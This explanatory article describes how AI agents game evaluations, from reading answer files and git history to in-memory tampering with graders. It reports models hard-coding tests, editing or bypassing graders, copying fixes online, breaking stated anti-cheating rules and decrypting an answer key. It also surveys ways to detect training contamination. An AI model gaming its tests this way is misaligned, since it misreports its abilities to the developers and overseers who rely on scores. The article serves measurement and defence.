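# Gaming an AI evaluation with read access alone

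## What it means to game an evaluator without changing it

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a task and applies a grading rule to its output. Developers use the scores to compare models, to decide which version to release and, in reinforcement learning, to provide the reward that shapes the next version. These uses assume that a higher score means a better system. But a score can also rise because the system or its developers learned something about the test, which they can do without changing it, just as a student can get a higher mark by seeing the exam paper in advance.

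The *optimizer* is whatever searches for a higher score. It may be a training run that adjusts a model's weights, a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files), a contestant on a leaderboard, or a laboratory choosing which model to publish. The *evaluator* is everything that turns a submission into a score: tests, reference answers, grading code, logs and, if a second language model grades the submission, that judge model and its instructions. The *harness* is the part of the evaluator that runs the submission, applies the tests and records the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes this evaluation harness from an "agent harness", the software that lets a model use tools but does not produce scores.

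*Read access* is the ability to see some part of the evaluator, or its output, without changing it. *Edit access* is the ability to change the code, data or running state that computes the score. *Gaming* means raising the score without having the ability or achieving the result the designers wanted it to measure. *Tampering* is gaming by changing the evaluator so that it no longer computes the intended score.

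Permission to write to files does not always give an agent edit access in this sense. On some coding benchmarks, an agent can change its own copy of the tests, but the harness restores the originals before grading. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, therefore records separately whether a gaming attempt was present and whether it could plausibly have changed the score. Weakening a hidden test counts as present but ineffective, because the harness overwrites the file.

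### Ten tests and a lookup table

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the prime numbers up to n. The grader calls the function on ten inputs and compares each result with the expected answer, such as 4 for n = 10 or 25 for n = 100. The agent can read the file that holds these inputs and answers.

An honest solution has to find primes, but a dishonest one can look up the answers in a ten-row table and return 0 for any other input. Programmers call this special-casing. The dishonest solution scores 10 out of 10, but for inputs outside the table it is right only for n = 0 and n = 1, where there are no primes.

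If the agent can also edit the grader, it can make the grader record a pass whatever the function returns. An empty function then scores 10 out of 10, and it would also pass any additional tests the agent had never seen, as long as the edited grader marks them. Restoring the original grader would drop the empty function's score to zero, but the lookup table would keep its score because that score doesn't depend on a change to the grader.

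*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) creates a real version of this situation with 154 hard programming problems. The agent works in a directory with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, and it can view and edit all four. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They treat hard-coding test cases and modifying the testing procedure as separate kinds of reward hacking, the field's usual name for gaming. They also identify heuristic solutions, which work for many of the tests without solving the problem, such as a prime counter that is correct for small n and returns a constant for large n. They call these misaligned behavior but not reward hacking, since a heuristic may be the best the agent could do. The boundary between gaming and bad work is therefore also unclear, and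 rules about file permissions won't resolve it.

### What there is to read

Read access comes in several strengths. From weakest to strongest, in the ten-test example:

1. The total score. The agent learns "7 out of 10" and nothing else. It can still submit variants and keep whichever scored higher. A submission chosen in the light of earlier scores is an adaptive query.
2. Per-item results. Ten separate passes and fails tell the agent which of its changes fixed which test.
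3. The test inputs. The agent knows that the grader will ask about 10, 30 and 100, but it must still find the answers. Any method will do, however slow, since it only has to work ten times.
4. The expected answers. Now the agent can copy the table without knowing what a prime number is.
5. The grading code, or the judge's prompt. This shows what the comparison will accept. If the code allows an error of 1%, the formula n/(ln n − 1) passes at n = 1,000, where it gives about 169 against a true count of 168. A judge model's prompt plays the same part for essays and research reports: it lists what earns marks.

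The order is rough. Grading code that contains no answers can be less useful than the answers alone. And if the items are true-or-false questions, an agent that sees per-item results can get the complete answer key from a single submission by answering "true" throughout. Leaks can also fall between two rungs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had seen only the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent used an invented constant to calculate a value that began with those six characters, submitted it, and received full credit from the grader.

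Reading the answers is a common way to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants bait files in command-line tasks and logs which agents open them. It models two hacks that it describes as common on such benchmarks: finding and reading either a hidden copy of the solution or the held-out tests.

Grading code ranks highest partly because it also shows an agent where to edit. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent testing organisation METR, compares the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 model on two task suites. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on the suite where the model could see the entire scoring function. METR says this visibility may be one reason, but notes that the tasks in that suite were also harder and ran on different scaffolding. Several of the hacks METR found were edits.

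### Where tampering begins

The distinction is older than coding agents. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divided reward hacking into reward gaming, where an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also excludes "gaming" from tampering. Both papers use "gaming" more narrowly than the definition above, to cover only cases without tampering.

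The line between gaming an evaluator and changing it is harder to draw in software, because many harnesses run the submission in the same process that grades it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes one such evaluator, which uses pytest, a standard Python testing tool. Pytest executes the submitted code and also loads files that come with it, and a submission can exploit this to make pytest report failures as passes. This is tampering even though the test file is unchanged, because the submission has altered the running state that computes the score. METR found that o3 did something similar when it replaced the evaluation function, in memory, with one that always reported success.

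A submission that returns an object coded to equal everything is a borderline case. When the grader checks whether the returned value equals 25, the programming language lets the object's own code determine the result, so the check passes. METR saw o3 do this too. No file has changed and the grader's code runs as written, so one could call this exploiting a badly specified comparison. One reason to call it tampering instead is that Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, the information it receives about the world. An object that misrepresents its own value looks much like corrupted input.

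The always-equal object behaves like an edit to the evaluator in three ways. It passes tests that the agent never saw, it needs no knowledge of the answers, and it fails when the comparison happens where the submission can't affect it. Hu and colleagues built a strict evaluator that makes the comparison this way, by loading the solution in a separate process, calling the function directly and comparing the returned values as text. Both the altered reporting and the always-equal object fail there. Anyone estimating how much an agent gains from an edit should count the object as one because it behaves like one, even though a check for changed test files would find nothing.

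Some runs combine reading with tampering. In another METR case, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its submission read the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it. It also tampered with the timing by disabling the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the routine appeared to take almost no time.

Editing the tests is not always gaming, either. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran agents on nine *EvilGenie* problems with defective tests, such as tests that rejected valid answers. Agents edited the test files in 95 episodes across the four main conditions, and in 70 of those they submitted a correct solution. Gomez counts all 95 as reward hacking, arguing that a definition based on acts is unambiguous. Reading the test files does not count, but hard-coding answers from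 them does, and this was the main technique among the hacks that the study's code-reading judge confirmed.

The line between gaming an evaluator and changing it is even less clear when the evaluator is a person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studied models that manipulate users into giving good ratings. It called this "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", reserving "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user, but conceded that the mathematics would allow either term.

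### Contamination, grader gaming and whose rules count

Hamin and Edelman classify cheating differently in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which a model accesses information that improperly reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

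This division differs from the one between reading and editing. Solution contamination involves reading, though the source may be a public website rather than part of the evaluator. Grader gaming includes both reading and editing, since CAISI applies the term to hard-coding the values that tests check and to bypassing the tests altogether. The lookup table and the edited grader would both count as grader gaming, although only the lookup table fails on fresh tests. If the ten answers had been in a file that the agent was not supposed to reach, the lookup table would also count as solution contamination.

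CAISI uses "contamination" to mean *run-time lookup*, in which a model looks up answers during the evaluation, whether in files, memory or version history, or on the internet. *Training contamination* means that test items or answers were in the data the model learned from. Unlike training contamination, run-time lookup can spoil a test written after the model was finished.

Definitions also differ in whose standard they apply. CAISI's *Background* to the same study uses the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action that tries to reach a goal through a shortcut and is either outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. That definition suits research on how models behave, because it includes failed attempts.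 CAISI's standard is better for judging a score. If nobody forbade opening the test file, the agent broke no rule by using the lookup table, but its 10 out of 10 is still no evidence that it can count primes.

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI go further and leave conduct out of the basic measure. They call any run that earns full credit a surface pass, and call the pass unearned if the solution does not reflect the intended capability. The *integrity gap* is the share of surface passes that are unearned, including those where the agent did nothing devious and the grader was just weak. For the stronger label of "violation", they require evidence of a mechanism, intent and relevance to the grade.

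### Three senses of "as effective as editing"

How well reading an evaluator works compared with editing it depends on whether one measures how high the score is, how much effort it takes to reach, or how much of the gain remains under a different check.

On height, the two routes tie in the ten-test example. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define inflation as

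G = S_exploit − S_intended,

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. For an agent that cannot count primes at all, G is 1.0 by either route, on a scale from 0 to 1. Weaker read access may leave the score short of that. Access also counts for nothing until the agent uses it and the grader gives credit for the result: an agent that opens the answer file and then writes an honest function has a G of zero.

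The effort of gaming an evaluation consists of the submissions, computation and skill that an optimizer uses. An optimizer that can edit the grader needs only one edit, however many tests there are. A table of copied answers grows with the test set but takes little effort to make, and a submission that opens the answer file while it runs doesn't grow at all. Gaming takes more effort without the answers, because an optimizer with only the inputs has to work out every answer, and one with only the total score has to make repeated submissions.

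The routes differ in whether the gain lasts. *Fresh tests* are items from the same source that the optimizer has neither read nor been scored on. A *clean evaluator* is an untampered copy that also isolates the submission from the grading process. Without that isolation, a submission that alters reporting while it runs would do the same to the new copy.

| Submission | Ten visible tests | Fresh tests, same evaluator | Ten visible tests, clean evaluator |
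|---|---|---|---|
| Working prime counter | 10/10 | passes | 10/10 |
| Lookup table | 10/10 | fails nearly all | 10/10 |
| Empty function, edited grader | 10/10 | passes | 0/10 |
| Code that alters reporting | 10/10 | passes | 0/10 |
| Always-equal object | 10/10 | passes | 0/10 |

Two common measurements follow from the table, and each fails to detect one route. The *generalization gap* is the score on the tests used for optimizing minus the score on fresh tests. It is close to 1 for the lookup table and 0 for the edited grader, provided the edited grader also marks the fresh tests. The difference between the reported score and a trusted one is 0 for the lookup table and 1 for the edited grader.

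Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, found the same independence when they tested defences. They ran a scripted attacker on three machine-learning tasks, where it could rewrite the evaluation code or read held-out data during training. When they scored the runs with untouched external code, rewriting the evaluator gained nothing, but the attacker still read the held-out data in every episode. When they blocked the reads instead, it successfully tampered with the evaluator in every episode. Only both defences together stopped both attacks.

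## Finding the answers an agent can read during a test

To block reads, an evaluator first has to find every place where an agent could read an answer. It makes sense to start with the agent's own files and work outwards to the open internet, because the nearest places are the easiest to check and the evaluator controls them completely. All the cases below involve run-time lookup, and closing these routes does not address training contamination.

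Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the agent must break into a system or analyse a file to find a secret string called the flag. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs from open-source software, and an agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. People have already solved the problems in both, and many of the solutions are public.

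### Workspace files and task configuration

An agent's working directory may hold solution scripts, reference outputs or tests that the designers meant to hide. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues tested 22 models on Cybench challenges in *Every Model Cheats* (2026). In 15 of 506 runs with no rule against cheating, the agent searched its sandbox (the isolated computer it ran on) for the flag or the evaluation software's files.

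CAISI found a leak of this kind in its own setup. A Cybench task configuration file accidentally contained the flag, and agents found it. CAISI gives no count for this case. The fix only required removing one line from the file. An evaluator can catch such leaks before the first run by searching everything the agent can open, including environment variables, for the expected answer. This works for a flag, which is a fixed string, but less well for a bug fix, which can take many forms.

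On one of METR's programming tasks, agents often assumed that the answers to the contest problems were available and wrote code to read them, although METR hadn't supplied any. METR classified this as reward hacking but doubted whether the attempts were cheating, since there were no answers to read.

Even an ordinary program can reveal that an answer exists. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The sandbox contained a newer copy of jq without the bug. When the agent failed to reproduce the bug, it inferred that someone had already fixed it and looked for the fix.

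Resetting files before grading undoes an agent's edits, but it doesn't stop the agent from using answers it has read. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models that CAISI examined edited the tests at least once, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often, at eight times. The reset undid all of these edits.

### Process memory

A submission that runs inside the grading program may be able to read that program's memory. o3 obtained the answer this way in the graphics-processor case described earlier. According to a comment in o3's code, its routine would do the real computation if it found no ready-made answer. An evaluator who tried the routine outside the grading program might therefore have seen nothing wrong.

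METR doesn't count this kind of reading separately from other reward hacking. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across HCAST, one of its two task suites, and in every o3 run on one task in the other suite, RE-Bench.

Evaluators can fix this by computing the reference answer only after the submission has finished, or by keeping it in a separate process that the submission can't inspect. They also need to protect the timer separately, since o3 tampered with that too.

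### Version history

Programmers usually keep a project's history in Git, a system that stores each change as a "commit". A benchmark built from old bugs should give the agent the project as it stood before the fix, but some copies of SWE-bench Verified also contained later commits. An agent could search those later commits for the one that fixed the bug.

IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model from 2026, had an initial reported score of 81.4% on the benchmark. Machine Herald (2026), relaying an analysis by Berkeley researchers, reports that the model had copied the answer from the commit history in 24.4% of its runs. According to aicybr's review of the model, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developers had used outdated copies of the test environment, and a new run in the official environment gave 76.2%. If these second-hand accounts are right, the score fell by only 5.2 points, so the model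 could presumably have fixed most of the bugs in the copied runs unaided.

CAISI searched its own logs for the same behaviour. In some runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had viewed later commits, but CAISI found no case where the model had read the official solution to the bug it was fixing.

There are two ways to close this route. Cursor deletes the whole history before the agent starts, replaces it with a single commit and restores the original history for scoring. Superconductor, a company that benchmarks coding agents, removes only the changes made after the starting point, so that agents can still consult earlier ones as a working engineer would. It began doing this after finding 12 runs in which agents had searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for the true fix.

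The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later commits from their official images. Evaluators still need to inspect the copies they run, because older ones may still contain those commits. Cursor had made its copies before the fix, and IQuest's developers were also using old images.

### Package repositories

Agents often need to install software libraries from public package repositories, which normally offer the newest version. If the task is to fix an old bug in a library, the newest version already contains the fix.

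CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install what they needed. On two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to find newer code and copy the fix, either by reading the code on GitHub or by installing the latest release and opening its source files. Hamin and Edelman put such lookups at no less than 0.1% of logs across five models. Four of those models had no detected cases, and the rate for o3 alone is 0.4%.

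CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends running coding evaluations fully offline, with the necessary libraries installed in advance. Cursor's harness still lets agents reach approved package repositories, and Jain calls this a best-effort control. Such a harness leaves open one of the two routes o3 used unless it also limits which versions an agent can install.

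### The open internet

CAISI found four Cybench runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the model solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. These runs were 0.3% of the logs.

Cursor's figures for newer agents are far higher. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real bugs. In 57% of them, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it extracted the fix from the Git history. The agent retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed. When Cursor removed the Git history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

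Cursor sells a coding agent and prefers its own private benchmark, so it has some interest in showing that public ones are unreliable. But its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result easier to believe.

The leak also changed how models ranked. Of the 18 configurations Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 ranked ninth with open access and last with restricted access. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting rose from 15th to eighth when access was restricted. Someone choosing between models can't assume that looking up answers raises every score by a similar amount.

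Web research tests require internet access, so an evaluator can't take the agent offline as they could for a coding test. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts online, and its answer key is encrypted. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of AI incidents, describes how the model realised it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the key. Encryption keeps agents from finding the answers by accident, but an agent that recognises the test may still be able to decrypt them.

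Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions in its multi-agent run of BrowseComp, extended its list of blocked pages to remove the leaks, and ran those questions again. Eight of the answers were still correct, so the overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Blocking a single site can also lower scores. CAISI reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a study in which agents with search tools found the correct labels online for only about 3% of questions, so the 15% fall probably applies to the questions with leaked answers, not to whole benchmarks.

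Agents also use the internet legitimately, so a test that blocks too much of it may understate what they could do in real work. On cyber challenges, CAISI saw agents consult documentation and a public database of factored numbers. It now plans to allow package installation and a list of approved sites on those tests.

### Traces left by earlier agents

The last place to check is any storage shared between runs, where one agent may leave notes, cached files or a finished solution for the next. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents shared information with one another during a July 2026 security incident that affected OpenAI and Hugging Face, and their attempts to look up solutions online were a main cause of it.

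There is little evidence on how often such traces raise scores, but the precaution is easy. Evaluators can start each run from a clean copy and give it no storage that another run can read. Logs need the same isolation. Kouremetis and colleagues allowed an agent to recover its own earlier output, but counted searching the platform's stored session records as cheating.

### How 22 models behaved on the same tasks

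Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran the most systematic of these studies. They gave 22 models from seven providers the 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. Each agent had a command line, file access, and tools for searching and reading the web, and was limited to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

Every model attempted every challenge under three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention cheating. The standard version told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag in the task infrastructure or online. The severe version listed prohibited actions, told the agent that the evaluators were monitoring it, and threatened automatic failure.

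This produced 1,518 runs. The researchers audited all of them with an AI judge, pattern-matching software and human review. They excluded 23 from the results because one model had ended most of its attempts almost immediately under the standard instructions. They distinguish the *pass rate*, the share of runs that submitted the right flag, from the *solve rate*, the share that did so with no sign of cheating.

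| Instructions | Pass rate | Passes involving cheating | Solve rate | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 34.4% | 8.5% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, didn't pass a single challenge. Of the 167 baseline runs with a cheating attempt, 161 involved web search. In one of those runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages on honest attempts before it searched for the challenge by name, found a published write-up and adapted the technique.

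The instructions reduced cheating, and the number of honest solutions rose from 132 at baseline to 174 under each of the other two conditions, so many of the agents that looked up an answer at baseline could probably have solved the challenge without it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges at baseline but cheated on 11 of them. Under the standard instructions, it passed 20 without cheating.

This matters for the paper's headline claim that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. The figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten challenges at baseline but solved only two of them cleanly. Under the standard instructions it solved nine cleanly, which suggests its real ability was much closer to ten than to two. The researchers ran each combination only once and estimate that chance alone can move a model's result by about four challenges in 23, but the changes for both models are larger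 than that.

On the hardest challenges, though, looking up answers helped agents considerably. Baseline agents passed three of the cryptography challenges a total of 20 times, and they cheated in all 20 passes. Agents given the standard or severe instructions solved those three challenges without cheating only once in total.

Under the severe instructions, eight models still had at least one cheated pass. The number of runs with web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number that probed the sandbox rose from 15 to 20, and seven models that hadn't probed it at baseline now did. In seven runs the model referred to the rule and then broke it. One Qwen model noted that it should not read a write-up it had found, but read it about 80 messages later.

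Instructions may work less well on other models and tasks. When METR tried several wordings with o3 on a single task in 2025, telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still planned to reward hack in most runs. An instruction is easy to add, but an evaluator should still seal the environment and test whether the model being evaluated follows the instruction.

### Why earlier audits found so much less

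Dreadnode's 37.1% is more than a hundred times CAISI's 0.3% on the same benchmark, partly because Dreadnode's figure is a share of passes, while CAISI's is a share of all logs, including failures. As a share of all baseline runs, Dreadnode's figure is 78 of 506, or 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's. The Meerkat study, another audit that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found cheating in 16 of 464 passes, or 3.4%.

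Different definitions of cheating account for some of the rest. Dreadnode's judge treated a search for a write-up as cheating even if the search returned nothing, so if the agent then solved the challenge by itself, its pass would still count as cheating. CAISI counted only runs in which the agent had solved the challenge by finding the answer, and used human review to confirm them.

Dreadnode gave its agents a web search function, whereas the agents that CAISI caught reached the internet through general programming tools.

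Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that other evaluators' default instructions may already have been suppressing cheating. That can't explain the difference from CAISI's results, because CAISI acknowledges that it hadn't told models not to look up flags online. What the instructions prohibit also affects whether "cheating" is the right word for the baseline runs, which meet CAISI's intent-based definition but arguably not AISI's, since nobody had ruled out a web search.

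The models' age probably matters too. CAISI's Cybench logs included many older models, and only two of the most recent, o3 and GPT-5, found flags online. Greater capability doesn't seem to be the reason, since Kouremetis and colleagues found no relationship between a model's solve rate and how often it tried to cheat. AISI also found no clear trend with capability in its cyber tests, although every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time. It attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. The conditions of a test can matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%, while in Dreadnode's study the same model tried to cheat in 56.5% of baseline runs and 8.7% of runs under the severe instructions.

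### Correcting the score

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the solve rate beside the pass rate. If the audit has caught the lookups, an agent's unaided ability should usually lie between the two. The pass rate is too high because it includes answers the agent could only have copied. Counting every task with a lookup as a failure makes the solve rate too low, since the agent could have solved some of those tasks unaided.

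A better estimate comes from running the test again with lookup blocked. The difference can be large:

| Test | Original score | Lookup passes counted as failures | New run with lookup restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro (Jain) | 87.1% | about 32% | 73.0% |
| 22 models on Cybench (Kouremetis and colleagues) | 41.5% | 26.1% | 34.4% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent, on BrowseComp (Anthropic) | 86.81% | about 85.9% | 86.57% |

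The approximate values are calculated from the published shares and counts. The new Cybench run relied on the severe instructions instead of a technical block, and the 34.4% excludes passes that still involved cheating. For BrowseComp, Anthropic reran only the flagged questions.

The results for Opus 4.8 Max show that both the original score and the audit can be misleading. The model retrieved the fix in most of its successful runs, yet kept most of its score when it could no longer do so. Someone who saw only the audit would conclude that it could fix about a third of the bugs, while someone who saw only the original score would conclude nearly nine in ten. The restricted score could be too low, since blocking the internet may also remove legitimate help.

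If a new run isn't possible, the evaluator must decide how to treat the runs that involved cheating. CAISI suggests finding and discarding them when they are rare, and marking them as failures automatically when they are common. In Dreadnode's baseline, counting them as failures gives a solve rate of 26.1%, while discarding every run with a cheating attempt leaves 132 solutions in 339 runs, or 38.9%. The second rate is higher than the solve rate under either set of anti-cheating instructions. Agents cheated most on the challenges they found hardest, so discarding those runs makes the remaining test easier.

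## Checking whether a model saw the tests in training

Blocking lookups during a run doesn't help if the model learned the answers in training. Developers train language models on text and code from the public web, which includes many benchmarks and their solutions. A model trained on the answers has in effect read them without opening a file or visiting a website during the evaluation, so an audit of its actions may find nothing.

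### How exposure in training raises a score

The simplest way for a model to benefit from seeing the tests in training is to memorise the answers verbatim. *Reveree* (2026), a study of how well agents reverse-engineer programs, gave models only the descriptions of public hacking challenges, without the programs to analyse. Claude Opus 4.7 still produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from the picoCTF competition, but no model produced any for those from NYU-CTF, another competition. Like the lookup table in the prime-counting example, memorised answers don't help on new tests.

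Training data can also contain a test item in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate there, and so did 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces.

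Semantic duplicates can also raise scores on unseen test items. The researchers added rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, to the training data of three small models. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. Comparing scores on the two halves would show only 3 to 6 points of inflation, because both scores had risen.

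The effect may be smaller in ordinary training. The researchers duplicated each item at a realistic rate of four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, but they duplicated all 125 items at once. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also came from the clean model getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The gain over the clean model's fifth pass is 5 points.

Some gains of this kind are real learning. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on paraphrased MBPP problems, its score on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Someone measuring programming ability has little reason to object to that gain.

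A model can also benefit from knowing a test's format. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes new test items that follow a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning. It cites models that did well on newly written word problems but often failed when someone changed the names and numbers or added an irrelevant clause. Fresh tests in the same format give the model the same advantage, so the evaluator has to vary the format to detect it. Training on texts that only share a subject with the test doesn't seem to be enough to raise scores much. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates, its MuSR score barely changed.

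### How contamination happens by accident

The Olmo team filtered Olmo 3's training data to remove benchmark items, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in the model's reinforcement learning data. The team reports ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because the team publishes its data, so the finding doesn't show that Olmo is more contaminated than closed models.

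A laboratory can also train a model on test items without handling the benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) lists several routes, including third-party data and distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher memorised a test, the student may learn parts of it.

Keeping a test private prevents only direct exposure to its items. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics test written from published case reports. Nobody leaked the test, but a model trained on the reports may have learned the answers from them. The same applies to a forecasting question if the model's training data extends past the event.

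### Searching for overlap

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words with GPT-3 and for shared strings of 50 characters with GPT-4. A match is good evidence of exposure, although it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the model didn't see the tests, because filters can miss semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to semantic duplicates they had confirmed. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

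Approximate search works better than exact search because it also accepts near matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that does this on trillion-word collections, and lists 36 benchmark items that exact search missed. But someone still has to judge whether each near match reveals anything about the test, and nobody outside the laboratory can search a closed model's training data.

Outsiders can search a model's output instead. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents rebuild public software projects from a specification, and the researchers measure how much of the resulting code also appears in the original:

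containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

Here G₁₂ and R₁₂ are the collections of 12-token sequences in the generated code and the original, where a token is a short unit of code such as a name or a bracket. Claude Fable 5's overlap exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one. Claude Opus 5's exceeded 50% on 25 tasks, and eight other models never exceeded 50%. Some overlap is normal because programmers follow common conventions, but these can't explain 98%. The measure doesn't distinguish code the model remembered from code it looked up during the run, so an evaluator also needs to know what the agent could access.

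### Testing for a remembered order

Another check uses the order of the test items. Many benchmarks would work equally well in any order, but the public copy has a fixed one. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), Oren and colleagues reasoned that a model should assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders only if it was trained on the published copy.

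An evaluator can measure the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's examples in their published order, then compare it with the probabilities for 999 random orders. If the model was not trained on the benchmark, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. This known rate of false alarms is the method's main advantage over other memory tests. Oren and colleagues tried it on a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose training data included planted test sets, and the method could detect even small sets that appeared only a few times. They then tested four public models and found little evidence of strong, widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and small open models, and found contamination in every model except the Gemma base model.

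The test needs the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services don't provide. It also misses paraphrased items and items that the developer shuffled before training. A positive result doesn't show whether the model gained anything from the exposure.

For current closed models, researchers more often ask the model to complete a benchmark item from memory. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 this way. All three reconstructed missing parts of existing benchmark items more often than missing parts of newly generated ones. The new items serve as a baseline, because a model can sometimes guess the missing part from patterns in the questions.

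### Writing a parallel test

An evaluator who can see neither the training data nor the probabilities can write new items to match the old ones. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, creating GSM1k to match the public arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. If a model does worse on the new problems, and they are no harder, it has probably benefited from exposure to the old ones.

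Unlike overlap searches and ordering tests, a parallel test measures the effect on the score. But a small gap between the original and parallel scores doesn't prove that the original was sound. The MuSR experiment was a small parallel test, and scores on the unseen half were inflated too. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. Their own control for MuSR didn't meet this condition because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. Its flat score there is therefore only weak evidence that the gains were shallow.

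### Comparing items from before and after the cutoff

An evaluator can also compare a model's scores on older bugs with its scores on bugs reported after its release, since it can't have trained on those reports. The newer bugs may be harder, though. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 46.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 newer ones from another benchmark, SWE-rebench, and nobody knows how much of that difference comes from contamination.

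Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by keeping the items the same. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compares models with different training cutoffs on one benchmark, though later models may also do better because they are more capable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses other benchmarks as a reference to look for a rise in scores specific to one benchmark after its release.

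In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the items instead. They reworded each bug report, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered its code, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. Software translated the agent's work back into the original names, so the official tests still applied.

| Model and test | Original | Disguised | Change |
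|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
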